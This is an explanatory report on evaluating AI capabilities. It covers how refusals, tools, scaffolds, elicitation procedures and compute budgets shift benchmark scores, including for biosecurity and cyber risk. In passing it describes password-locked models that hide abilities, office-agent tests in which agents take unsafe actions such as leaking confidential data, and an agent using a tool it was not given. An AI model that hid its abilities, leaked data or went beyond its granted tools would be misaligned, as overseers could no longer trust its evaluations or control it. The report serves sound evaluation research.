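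Some models returned empty replies. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 did so in about 78% of conversation turns, which Jin and colleagues attribute to filters on the provider's servers. They count an empty reply as a refusal when scoring resistance, which gives Opus 4.5 a score of 99.6. Its score falls to 28.8 if scenarios with only empty replies count as zero. The model's resistance without the filter could be anywhere between these scores, although it resisted well in the conversations where it returned text.

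In the knowledge test, an empty reply counts as wrong. Opus 4.8 got 78.4% of the biology questions right, down from 84.7% for the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.8 may have known less biology, but a stricter filter could produce the same drop by blocking more replies.

FUSE is more useful for comparing models than for judging how dangerous any of them is. Only 304 of the knowledge questions concern specific hazards, and the rest test background science, but the ranking of the models barely changes when only those 304 count. Three human experts also marked a sample of the answers. The judge's harmfulness ratings were on average 18.4 points higher than the experts', and its ranking correlated only moderately with theirs (0.63). Resistance is not a capability in the sense used here, because it depends on the safeguards and not on what the model could do without them.

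### Current models against experts

The table gives OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

| Test | Questions | Expert baseline | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | 31% (about the 80th percentile of 36 experts) | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% (80th percentile of 19) | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Gryphon questions | 60 | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | 63.33% | 90.00% |
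| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12) | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra beats the baseline on VCT and TroubleshootingBench whether or not refusals count as correct. It beats the baseline on the Gryphon questions only if refusals count as correct, and it doesn't beat the ProtocolQA baseline either way. OpenAI's descriptions of the four tests mention no tools, but a note on costs allows for tool calls, so it isn't certain that the model worked without them. Anthropic reports a VCT score of 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 and compares it with the experts' average of 0.221, a lower standard than the 31% OpenAI uses. Astra and Mythos 5.1 both score well above either standard.

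The UK AI Security Institute mostly reports model performance as a relative percentage above or below its experts' scores, which can sound more dramatic than the scores themselves. Its experts averaged 38% on the biology questions, and the best models of 2025 scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%. On biology troubleshooting, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%. Models first outperformed experts on the photograph questions in mid-2025.

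The institute described chemistry as quickly catching up with biology. The two system cards add little about what models can do in chemistry without tools. OpenAI prioritizes biology because it considers the potential harm greater. Anthropic had three chemistry experts work with a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, but that model could search the web. Two of the experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it zero out of four.

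The baselines are fairly rough. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of the third- and fourth-best people. The institute's baseline includes "equivalent professionals", such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may know less about laboratory work than a practising virologist. OpenAI's baseline for the Gryphon questions uses the answer most experts chose, which is usually better than a single expert's.

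Comparisons with experts also depend on whether the experts could look things up. If they answer from memory, the comparison shows whether the model knows more than a specialist remembers. Giving them internet access tests whether the model offers more than a specialist could find, which is more relevant to risk because attackers have the internet too. Measuring uplift among novices would be better still, but that requires a study with people.

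### Leaked questions and worn-out tests

A high score may also mean that the questions or answers were in the model's training data, which researchers call *contamination*. OpenAI has never published the Gryphon questions, and the TroubleshootingBench procedures are not online. Compared with the experts, Astra does worst on ProtocolQA, which is based on public material and is where contamination would help most. This suggests that leaked answers are not the main reason for its high scores, though the expert groups and question difficulty also differ between the tests.

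The question format probably matters more, because it is much easier to recognise the right correction among several options than to write it. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% in September 2024 on multiple-choice questions about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% scored by human experts with internet access. Those questions come from LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA. Two years later, the far more capable Astra scores 41% on the open-ended version.

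A test is *saturated* when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Scores can rise quickly. According to Transformer, models reached human-level performance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a search engine, within a year of its release in 2023. OpenAI says the Gryphon questions may be saturated and TroubleshootingBench may be close, and it is considering retiring both. A test can stop being useful for ranking models well before scores reach 100%. On Anthropic's old version of VCT, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the updated version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, so their order reversed although the models hadn't changed.

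### The same model with and without tools

Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with and without tools on Chartography, a set of 100 tasks about reading specialised charts, such as survival curves and wind roses. The model scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% with an image-cropping tool and an isolated computing environment that contained the image file and standard software libraries. Anthropic used the maximum effort setting both times.

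Two older models gained even more from tools. Claude Fable 5 rose from 36.6% to 84.2%, and Claude Opus 5 from 29.6% to 83.0%. The gap between the best and worst of the three models shrank from 13 points to about 3. Someone who used the unaided scores to decide which model needed further testing might have passed over Opus 5, even though its score with tools is nearly twice Fable 5.1's score without them.

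On ArXivMath, a set of 49 problems from recent mathematics papers, tools made much less difference. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without them and 93.88% with them, a gain of five correct answers in 196 attempts. The gain was small partly because there was little room to improve. But tools removed about 76% of Fable 5.1's errors on the charts and only about 29% of Mythos 5.1's errors on the mathematics, so the size of the gain also depends on the task. Neither test involves anything dangerous, but together they show that a model's score without tools is not enough to predict how much tools will add.

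### What high and low scores support

For several years, developers used low scores as an argument for releasing models. Lawrence Chan of METR told the publication Transformer that they relied on the scores implicitly, reasoning that a model that can't pass a biology quiz can't help anybody make a weapon. A low score, like any failure without tools, never proved that a model couldn't help, but it was reasonable evidence when models were failing easy questions and tools were poor. Around the start of 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep AI systems under control, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

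In biology, the two companies no longer make this argument for their best models. OpenAI treats Astra as having reached the High level in its framework and keeps the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Both describe this as a precaution, and OpenAI adds that laboratory studies with people may change its conclusion.

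A high score on a knowledge test may not mean that a model can do the related work. In a small pilot, Jin and colleagues gave three models 75 public multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, and every model scored at least 98.7%. One of them was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which came out in 2023. At the end of that year, according to the UK AI Security Institute, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks.

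Biology could have a similar gap, because a project needs many correct answers, not just a good average. If someone needs ten pieces of advice and the model has an independent 83% chance of getting each one right, all ten will be right only about 16% of the time. The person can improve the odds by asking again when something goes wrong, but only if they notice the problem. They also need materials, equipment and enough practical skill to follow the advice.

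The experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 found errors that are hard to notice. Its first plans were too optimistic, some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some yields and doses were guesses. It revised its plans readily when challenged. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of the mistakes, while others tended to carry them forward. Someone who needs the model because they lack expertise is therefore less likely to notice when it is wrong, and a test that grades each answer separately doesn't measure this.

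## What tools and a scaffold add

### Changing one component

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of tasks, and 60% once a tester connects a shell. The shell explains the extra 20 points only if nothing else changed. If $S(m,F)$ is the score of model $m$ with set-up $F$ (its tools, prompts and scaffold), the effect of adding a component $x$ is

$$\Delta_x(m,F)=S(m,F\cup\{x\})-S(m,F).$$

The model, the tasks and the rest of the set-up must be the same for both scores. The effect depends on what is already in $F$. A shell might add a lot for a model that can only write text, and almost nothing for one that already has a Python interpreter.

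Testers who add tools to a model can easily change something else by accident. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the scaffold, the software around a model, affects its score. If the model writes a tool call with a stray comma, one scaffold repairs it and another counts it as a failure. When a task outgrows the model's context, some scaffolds drop the oldest messages and others summarise them, so the model may lose something it needs in one scaffold but not in another. The web also changes between runs. BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, used live pages, and researchers who later saved copies found that many original answers had changed or become unreachable.

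Zhu and colleagues want testers to run all models in the same harness, which is the right design for comparing models. To measure what a tool adds, the tester keeps the model fixed and changes the tool. Neither design shows the most that a model can do, because a shared harness may suit some models better than others. To measure that, the tester needs to run each model again in the best harness available for it.

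*Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, reports a test that isolates the effect of a single tool unusually well. Luebbert's team wrote 120 requests for records from a public database of genetic sequences, each with several conditions such as the place and date of collection, and checked the correct number of records by hand. When six agents had to work out the retrieval for themselves, their average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%. When the team gave them gget virus, a program it had written for such searches, every agent scored above 90%, and GPT-5.5 reached 99.7%.

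At least one of the agents, Claude Sonnet 4, could already search the web and run code, so the gain came from a better tool rather than from having tools at all. Without the program, Sonnet 4 answered the same request with 106 records, then 15, then 5, when the correct number was 266. The program largely eliminated this variation. But the same team designed the program and the test, and an agent has little left to do once it has translated a request into the program's options. Few tools fit their task so closely, so most would probably add less.

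In one of 360 runs where gget virus wasn't provided, GPT-5.5 found the program and used it without being told to. That was the only run that got the right answer to that request. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the tool was already among the system's reachable capabilities. An agent with web access can still find and use a tool that evaluators haven't given it.

### METR's elicitation procedure

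A tool adds nothing if the model can't call it. METR's guidelines on elicitation therefore begin with training the model, at a minimum, to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. The scaffold has to let the model reason in writing, run commands, see their output and work on tasks longer than the model's context. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluator uses the strongest.

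The evaluator then runs the agent on a set of development tasks, reads the failures and sorts them into three groups:

- *Spurious failures* have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the model claims that it can't use the internet when it has a browser, or a bug in the scaffold cuts off part of the instructions.
- *Real failures* have no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a technical concept, or fail to use information from earlier in the task.
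- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps on some tasks and could hurt on others. METR puts doing sums mentally instead of in code in this group, which is the mistake Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes made when it skipped its interpreter.

The evaluator fixes what they can and reruns the development tasks until no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every major type of failure, or at least the five most important if new types keep appearing. The agent then attempts the test tasks. Real failures count as failures. For spurious failures, METR allows the evaluator to fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the run and continue, or count the task as a success.

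These options can give different scores. Suppose an agent completes 30 of 100 tasks, and 20 of its 70 failures are spurious. Counting all 20 as successes gives a score of 50%. But if the agent would complete those 20 tasks at the same rate as the other 80, a rerun would add only 7 or 8 successes, for a score of about 38%. Counting them as successes is quicker and more cautious, but it assumes that the agent would have completed the rest of each task.

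Sorting real failures from spurious ones takes judgement, and an evaluator who wants a low score could call too many failures real. METR says that a spurious mistake in the model's behaviour should be one that an attentive person without expertise could spot and correct, and that it should keep recurring in the same direction. METR also asks for a written explanation of every failed run, which an outsider can check against the transcript. Low scores on easy tasks are a sign of poor elicitation, while much higher scores on the development tasks than on the test tasks are a sign that the evaluator has tuned the agent too closely to the development tasks. The evaluator can also try the elicitation procedure on a "password-locked" model, trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure doesn't bring out that ability, it may miss others.

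When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation with them, and it called its recommendations informed guesses. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* takes a similar approach, with a checklist that includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study and fixing egregious failures. AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers. A well-funded group could build a system in which several copies of a model criticise one another's work, while an amateur might try only a few prompts, so the same model could get a different result for each type of attacker.

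### GPT-4 in METR's 2024 experiment

In 2024, METR published an early measurement of how much this kind of work adds. METR gave a series of agents 195 tasks in 12 groups, including simple programming, repairing servers, estimating quantities and answering hard science questions using a web browser. It wanted to separate the effect of OpenAI's *post-training* (further training after a model has learned to predict text) from the effect of METR's own work on the agent.

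To measure the effect of post-training, METR tested different versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold, which provided only a shell and Python. The base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, even though METR had added a demonstration to its prompt. The June 2023 release succeeded on 30%. This gain was about as large as that from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

METR then kept the June 2023 release and improved the scaffold. It first switched to OpenAI's own format for tool calls, then added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. Finally, it trained a version of the same model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight actions the agent proposed at each step. The finished agent succeeded on 38% of the tasks.

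The scores of 30% and 38% each have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. If they were independent, the gain would be

$$8\pm\sqrt{6^2+6^2}\approx 8\pm 8.5 \text{ points},$$

so the better scaffold may have added nothing, or as much as 16 points. This is only approximate, because both agents attempted the same tasks, but METR also reports that the gain was not statistically significant.

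METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it well to work as an agent. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because METR tried a limited set of techniques, could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and expected that substantial improvement was still possible. The raw model's 5% is probably too low, since METR spent only a day or two working on its prompts. METR included some task groups because a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved at least one task in them, which could exaggerate the differences between agents of about that strength.

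METR also ran two publicly available agents, AutoGPT and a version built with the LangChain toolkit, on GPT-4. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent. A tester who had used only one of these two agents would have underestimated the model, with no sign that the scaffold was the cause.

### Missing instructions in ClawsBench

In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with recent models. They built imitations of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive, and wrote 44 office tasks. Of these, 20 are ordinary work, such as rearranging an on-call rota. The other 24 tempt the agent to do something harmful, such as sending confidential figures outside the company. A program scores each run by comparing the services' databases before and after.

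Li and colleagues use "scaffolding" in a narrower sense than the one used so far. They mean a set of instructions for each service, which the model opens when it needs them, and a prompt with ten general rules, such as to process every item on a list and never to leak confidential information. The table compares runs with neither text and runs with both, in a harness called OpenClaw that gives the model a restricted shell.

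| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, neither text | Ordinary tasks completed, both texts | Unsafe actions, neither text | Unsafe actions, both texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 63% | 0% | 23% |
| GLM-5 | 3% | 60% | 0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 58% | 4% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 56% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 53% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 39% | 0% | 23% |

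Opus 4.6 and Flash-Lite look equally incapable without the texts, but with them Opus completes 24 percentage points more of the tasks. The models failed at first mostly because they didn't know the commands. In runs without the instructions, agents made over a thousand errors by inventing commands, and between 39% and 65% of runs with neither text ended within three steps. METR would class this as a spurious failure, since its list of such failures includes those caused by missing facts about how the tools work.

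The harness can supply some of these facts. With neither text, GPT-5.4 completed 30% of the ordinary tasks in Codex and 1% in OpenClaw. The rate was higher in Codex because Codex already gives the model some information about its tools. When the models had both texts, the harnesses that Li and colleagues compared differed by at most 6 points.

In five combinations of model and harness, Li and colleagues also tried each text without the other. For the stronger models, either text was enough to raise the score from near zero to roughly 55–60%, and adding the other did little. They measure this with an *interaction*, which compares the effect of both texts together with the sum of their separate effects:

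$$I=S_{\text{both}}-S_{\text{instructions}}-S_{\text{rules}}+S_{\text{neither}}.$$

For Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw, $I$ was −60 points. Since $S_{\text{both}}$ was 56% and $S_{\text{neither}}$ was 0%, the two single-text scores must add up to 116%, an average of 58% each. A tester who added the instructions and the rules one after the other would conclude that whichever came second contributed nothing, although either text could produce the effect alone. This is the reverse of the break-in that needed both a network connection and money, but the remedy is again to test each addition without the other.

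The gains are probably smaller on new tasks. Li and colleagues wrote the ten rules after studying 1,200 runs on 40 of the tasks, and they describe the measured improvement as an upper bound until someone tests the rules on tasks they didn't use. A large part of the effect should still carry over, because any agent needs to know the right commands.

### Different harnesses for the same model

How a scaffold organises the work can also matter, even for a strong model. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) measured this on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave 139 of them to five models under three scaffolds, with three attempts at each. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In another, the model must write a complete plan before it can use any tools,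 and then carries it out. The most elaborate divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress.

The largest gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. GPT-5.5's gap on the same questions was about 6 points. Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold. That prediction was wrong. Among the Anthropic models, Opus gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions.

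The 28-point gap excludes runs disrupted by a software fault. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap shrinks to 14 points, because the fault mostly affected the scaffolds that did best. The agents also had different tools. The ReAct agent had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage over ReAct came from planning and how much from the tools.

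Programming seems to be different. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares 19 coding agents on 500 software problems. Agents with the same model but different frameworks both succeeded or both failed on 85–93% of the problems. Agents with the same framework but different models did so on 47–88%. Two agents' overall scores can't differ by more than the share of problems on which their results differ, so the largest possible gap is 15 points at 85% agreement and 7 points at 93%.

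The study also reports that the framework's contribution shrinks with each generation of models. This may be true for programming, where developers have had years to refine their agents and the models have trained heavily on similar work. But Starace's results and the office tasks suggest that it isn't true everywhere, so testers can't assume that the scaffold no longer matters on a new kind of task.

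### The fit between tools and task

In 2025, *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* introduced Corral, a set of four test environments in chemistry and materials science. The study found that performance depended on how well the tools matched the task, and that the choice of framework made surprisingly little difference. It measured the match with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A sophisticated framework couldn't make up for tools that didn't match the task. When the model already knew enough about the subject, the framework could add work without any benefit.

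This conflicts less with the large harness effects than it seems to, because Corral's two frameworks, ReAct and tool calling, differ only in how the model expresses an action. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a later study that uses Corral, explains that in ReAct the model writes its reasoning and its tool calls as one stream of text, while in tool calling the provider's interface separates out the tool's name and the values passed to it. The rest of the test is identical. The texts in ClawsBench changed what the model knew about its tools, and Starace's scaffolds differed in how they organised the work and partly in their tools, so it makes sense that those changes had larger effects.

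A poorly matched set of tools can be worse than the standard set. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review of AI agents for chemistry, mentions a test in which agents scored 28.6% with the standard tools and 21.0% with a different set. It also notes that, in Corral, which of the two frameworks did better depended on the model and on whether the task had one step or several. The average difference between frameworks may therefore be small partly because gains for some models cancel losses for others.

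A risk assessment should therefore specify which tools the agent had, because an agent that fails with a web search and a calculator might succeed with one specialised program. Testers need to choose tools that suit the harmful task, which takes expertise in the subject. Similarity between descriptions is only a rough guide, because a program can have an ideal description and still fail to run.

### The same biology with and without code

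When an agent fails a biology task that involves programming, it may lack the biology knowledge or be unable to run the code. *Same Biology, Different Scores*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tries to separate these two causes. It introduces DISSECT, a set of nine biosecurity tasks that includes two matched pairs. The tasks in each pair have the same scientific content, but only one requires code.

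Some models scored near the maximum on the version without code and near the minimum on the version with it. The ranking of the models could also flip. A simple way to see why is to treat success on the coding version as two steps:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{knows the science})\times P(\text{carries it out in code}\mid\text{knows the science}).$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that one model gets the science right 95% of the time but can implement it in code in only 20% of those cases, while another gets it right 70% of the time and can implement it in 80% of those cases. The first model scores higher when the task doesn't require code, 95% to 70%, but lower when it does, 19% to 56%. A single score for "biology capability" would not show this reversal.

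The two versions differ in what they require of the model as well as in what they give it, so the collapse doesn't show that access to code makes a model worse at biology. However, the paper reports that code tools could hurt performance on tasks that mainly required reasoning.

The tools could also change whether a model agreed to help. The model refused some requests only when it had a tool interface. Testers who mark refusals as wrong answers could mistake this for a loss of ability caused by the tools.

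The paper presents all of these findings as preliminary and its conclusions as conditional on whether they generalise. DISSECT has only two matched pairs, so something peculiar to one pair could produce a collapse or a change in the ranking. For now, the design is more useful than the numbers. A larger set of pairs, with several tasks for each piece of science, would let testers estimate how much of an agent's failure is due to programming and how likely a better scaffold is to fix it.

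### Agents that use biological software

Some biological software requires considerable expertise to operate. If an agent can operate it for people who lack that expertise, many more people can use it. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a report for the research organisation RAND, tested seven models on choosing and using such software.

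To test how well the agents choose a program, they wrote 61 questions and posed each one both as multiple choice, with 53 programs to pick from, and as an open question. The agents could search the web. Of the questions, 32 were about which program performs a certain function, and the other 29 described a particular design problem. On the function questions, six of the seven models scored above 80% in multiple choice, and all seven did slightly worse without the options. On the design problems, many scores were between about 30% and 70%.

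Part of that drop came from refusals by the model and blocks by a provider's filter, which Lee and colleagues call *denials*. But models that answered nearly everything also did worse. Lee and colleagues wrote the design problems separately instead of adding context to the function questions, so the design problems may just have been harder. Matched pairs like those in DISSECT would have shown how much the context itself mattered.

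Each agent had a copy of a published program, a shell, Python, a text editor and web search, and up to four hours for each attempt. In one case study, the agent had to reproduce a calculation from a published paper after Lee and colleagues had removed the relevant tables. An attempt succeeded only if the final number was within 0.01 of the correct one. In the other case study, the agent had to run a protein-design program and save the result. Six automatic checks tested, for example, whether the agent had used the right functions and whether the output was a suitable length. Nobody tested whether the designed proteins would work.

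The agents that attempted the calculation mostly succeeded, but not in all ten attempts. Their failures often came from a single mistake in handling data. In the design study, Grok 4.3 often gave up because its computer had no graphics processor, even though it had been told in its instructions that the ordinary processor was sufficient. Lee and colleagues think a user could correct this with a short follow-up message. Giving up for this reason looks like a spurious failure by METR's standards, so Grok's low score is probably weak evidence of what it could do with basic elicitation or a person watching.

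Lee and colleagues also varied how much biological information the prompt contained, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More information didn't reliably help. On the harder of the two protein-design targets, performance fell as the prompts became more detailed, possibly because the details distracted the agents from another data source they needed. The most detailed prompt for the easier target did help, because it included the exact information many agents had been missing. This resembles the Corral result, except that Lee and colleagues varied information instead of tools.

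Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which the researchers expected to be among the strongest models, produced little evidence on the more sensitive targets because denials blocked most of their attempts. On the harmless design target, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as reliable as the closed ones, but the tasks were too simple to rule out a gap in harder design work. Every agent had tools, so the study measures what the whole systems can do, not how much the tools added.

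An earlier test, *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2025), covers a longer chain of work with protein-design software. Agents have to retrieve a protein structure, choose an approach, use one program to generate variants and interpret another program's predictions about them. Three of the six models refused every task. The other three could often find information and identify the right programs, and could sometimes use them, but they planned and applied biological information inconsistently.

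The RAND study and ABLE suggest that agents can already do many of the separate steps but are less reliable in long unsupervised workflows. The tasks, models and scoring differ, so the change between 2025 and 2026 is not a measured trend. Both tests also cover only work done on a computer, so neither shows that anyone could turn the output into something that works in a laboratory.

### Agents that change or build their tools

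An agent that can program may not be limited to the tools it starts with. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an article by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the research organisation GovAI, argues that testers should examine whether an agent can operate a biological AI model, modify one and build a new one. Modification matters because some developers make their models safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Further training might undo this, and a coding agent lowers the skill required to do it. As evidence, the article describes a small case study in which an engineer without a biology background used a coding agent to modify an open biological model over one weekend.

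The case study had no control group, and the engineer had worked in AI, so it doesn't show what a complete beginner could do. Righetti and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept and judge its direct risk to be low because better public models already exist.

Whether agents could build dangerous new models depends partly on whether the necessary data has been collected, because programming skill can't easily replace it. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, cost around $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public collection of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion to assemble. But some narrow tasks may need only modest amounts of public data, though Righetti and colleagues say it is hard to predict which ones.

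*ReproBAIT* (2026) proposes a way to measure the ability to build such tools. An agent has to recreate a published biological AI tool, and its version receives a *reproduction fidelity*:

$$\text{fidelity}=100\%\times\frac{\text{score of the agent's version}}{\text{score of the released tool}}.$$

Both scores use the main metric from the tool's original publication. A fidelity of 100% means the agent's version matches the released one on that metric, and a higher figure means it does better. The agent can evaluate its work as it goes, but it never has access to the final test data, so it can't tune its version to the answers. A single metric can miss weaknesses that matter in practice, so *ReproBAIT* collects others too.

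If agents can build their own tools, a tester can't define the tools stage by a fixed list. A model with a shell, suitable data and enough computing power might write the program that the tester left out. Computing power will sometimes be the real limit, and a tester who records only which tools the agent had can easily overlook it.

### Changes in safety behaviour

Tools and scaffolds affect what a model is willing to do as well as what it can do. ClawsBench shows this most directly. With neither text, the models took unsafe actions in 0–4% of the runs designed to tempt them and safely completed at most 2% of those tasks. They could hardly act at all, so the low rate of unsafe actions isn't evidence of caution. With both texts, they took unsafe actions in 7–23% of the runs and safely completed 26–50% of the tasks.

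The instructions for the services raised the rate of unsafe actions, and the general rules offset some of the increase. The rules could also backfire. One rule was for the model to reject instructions hidden inside documents. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a legal notice that prohibited any changes to a set of contracts, mistook it for a hidden instruction and changed all five contracts.

The harness also affected how often the model acted unsafely. With the service instructions but not the rules, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took unsafe actions in 18% of runs in OpenClaw and 48% in Google's own Gemini CLI. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to Gemini CLI's safety checks, which *fail open*, meaning that an action goes through unless a check stops it. OpenClaw instead blocks any command that isn't on a short list.

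In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured the effect of scaffolds on a larger scale. He registered the main experiment in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. He collected 60,112 scored answers from six models. Four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, refusing harmless requests, and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Each model answered both directly and in each of three scaffolds.

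Two of the scaffolds, ReAct and a multi-agent design, each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set for treating scores as equivalent. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. In map-reduce, one step breaks a question into parts, several copies of the model work on the parts, and a last step combines their work into an answer.

Much of this drop seems to come from missing answer options. The benchmark items were often multiple choice, but the step that divided them up usually left out the options. The copies therefore answered open questions, and the last step had to match their answers to options the copies had never seen. Gringras tested the effect of format separately and found that switching between multiple choice and open answers changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 points on otherwise identical items. He scored the two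 formats differently, so the differences don't necessarily reflect a change in the model's behaviour.

The effects also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8, which average out to a gain of 1 point. Gringras concludes that testers need to measure safety in each configuration. Although he built the experiment mainly with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models he tested, the overall map-reduce result held up without it.

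None of his benchmarks asked for help with weapons or computer attacks, so the 0.8-point averages offer little reassurance about those risks. Some refusals in DISSECT depended on a tool interface, which suggests that responses to dangerous requests could be more sensitive to the set-up. Even a routine message can affect whether a model refuses. In ClawsBench, GPT-5.4 refused 39 runs in OpenClaw after reading a warning that authentication was disabled, but in Codex it read the same warning and kept working.

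## How the computing budget changes the result

Two testers can give the same model the same tools and still get different scores if one stops it sooner. Every agent test limits tokens, steps, time or money. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), these limits keep tests affordable and comparable, and until recently they seldom changed the result. Models that hadn't solved a task early mostly lost track of what they were doing, so a larger budget just cost more. In cybersecurity, this seems to have changed around November 2025. AISI and Irregular, a company that runs its own cyber evaluations, found that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow.

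### Counting tokens

Testers often set the budget in tokens, but they count them in different ways. Because a scaffold like Codex resends the history at every step, a model whose history averages 100,000 tokens over 100 steps reads 10 million tokens, even if it writes only 200,000. Most of this reading takes little computation, because the provider can reuse earlier processing of the same text (*cached* input).

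*Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of whether agents can build cheap programs to replace themselves, allows for this. It counts each cached input token as a tenth of a new input token, and each output token as two. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) adds up everything the model reads and writes, without weighting. If 9 million of the 10 million input tokens above were cached, the run would use 10.2 million tokens by the simple count and 2.3 million by the weighted one. A limit of 5 million would stop the run about halfway under the simple count but wouldn't affect it under the weighted one.

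### A score as one point on a curve

McFadyen and colleagues work at AISI, and their paper gives the details of a study that the institute summarised in July 2026 in AISI's *More compute, more capability*. They measured each model's score at every budget up to a large limit, which gives a curve instead of a single number. For tasks with a right answer, let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens that attempt $i$ had used when it first got the answer right. The score at budget $t$ is

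$$S(t)=\frac{\text{number of attempts with }\kappa_i\le t}{\text{number of attempts}}.$$

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task. Five succeed, after 0.4, 1, 3, 9 and 30 million tokens, and the other five have not succeeded by 50 million. The model scores 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens per attempt, 40% with 10 million and 50% with 50 million. A tester who stopped at 1 million would record eight failures, although three of those attempts would have succeeded with a larger budget.

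$S(t)$ can't fall as $t$ grows, because an attempt that has succeeded stays successful. Any score is therefore a lower bound on the score with a larger budget. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the true figure is probably higher. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast it is rising from the last doubling of the budget:

$$g=\frac{S(T)-S(T/2)}{\log_{10}2},$$

where $T$ is the limit. This gives the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. If a model went from 57% to 60% over the last doubling, $g$ would be about 10. They treat anything below 1 as a plateau.

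A plateau can result from the rules of the test rather than the limits of the model. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On the mathematics problems, when the model got no feedback on whether its answers were right, 94% of attempts ended this way and 6% ran out of tokens. A better scaffold might have helped the model stop repeating itself and make progress in some of those attempts.

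### AISI's seven benchmarks

The main experiment tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model made ten attempts at each task, five with feedback after every submission on whether the answer was right and five without. AISI added data from two sets of cyber tests it had already run in much the same way.

Models needed budgets of at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the institute's 71 narrow cyber tasks, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro.

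The paper's figures for the same two benchmarks look much smaller because they start from the largest budgets that other testers typically use. The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, puts the gains on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
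| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
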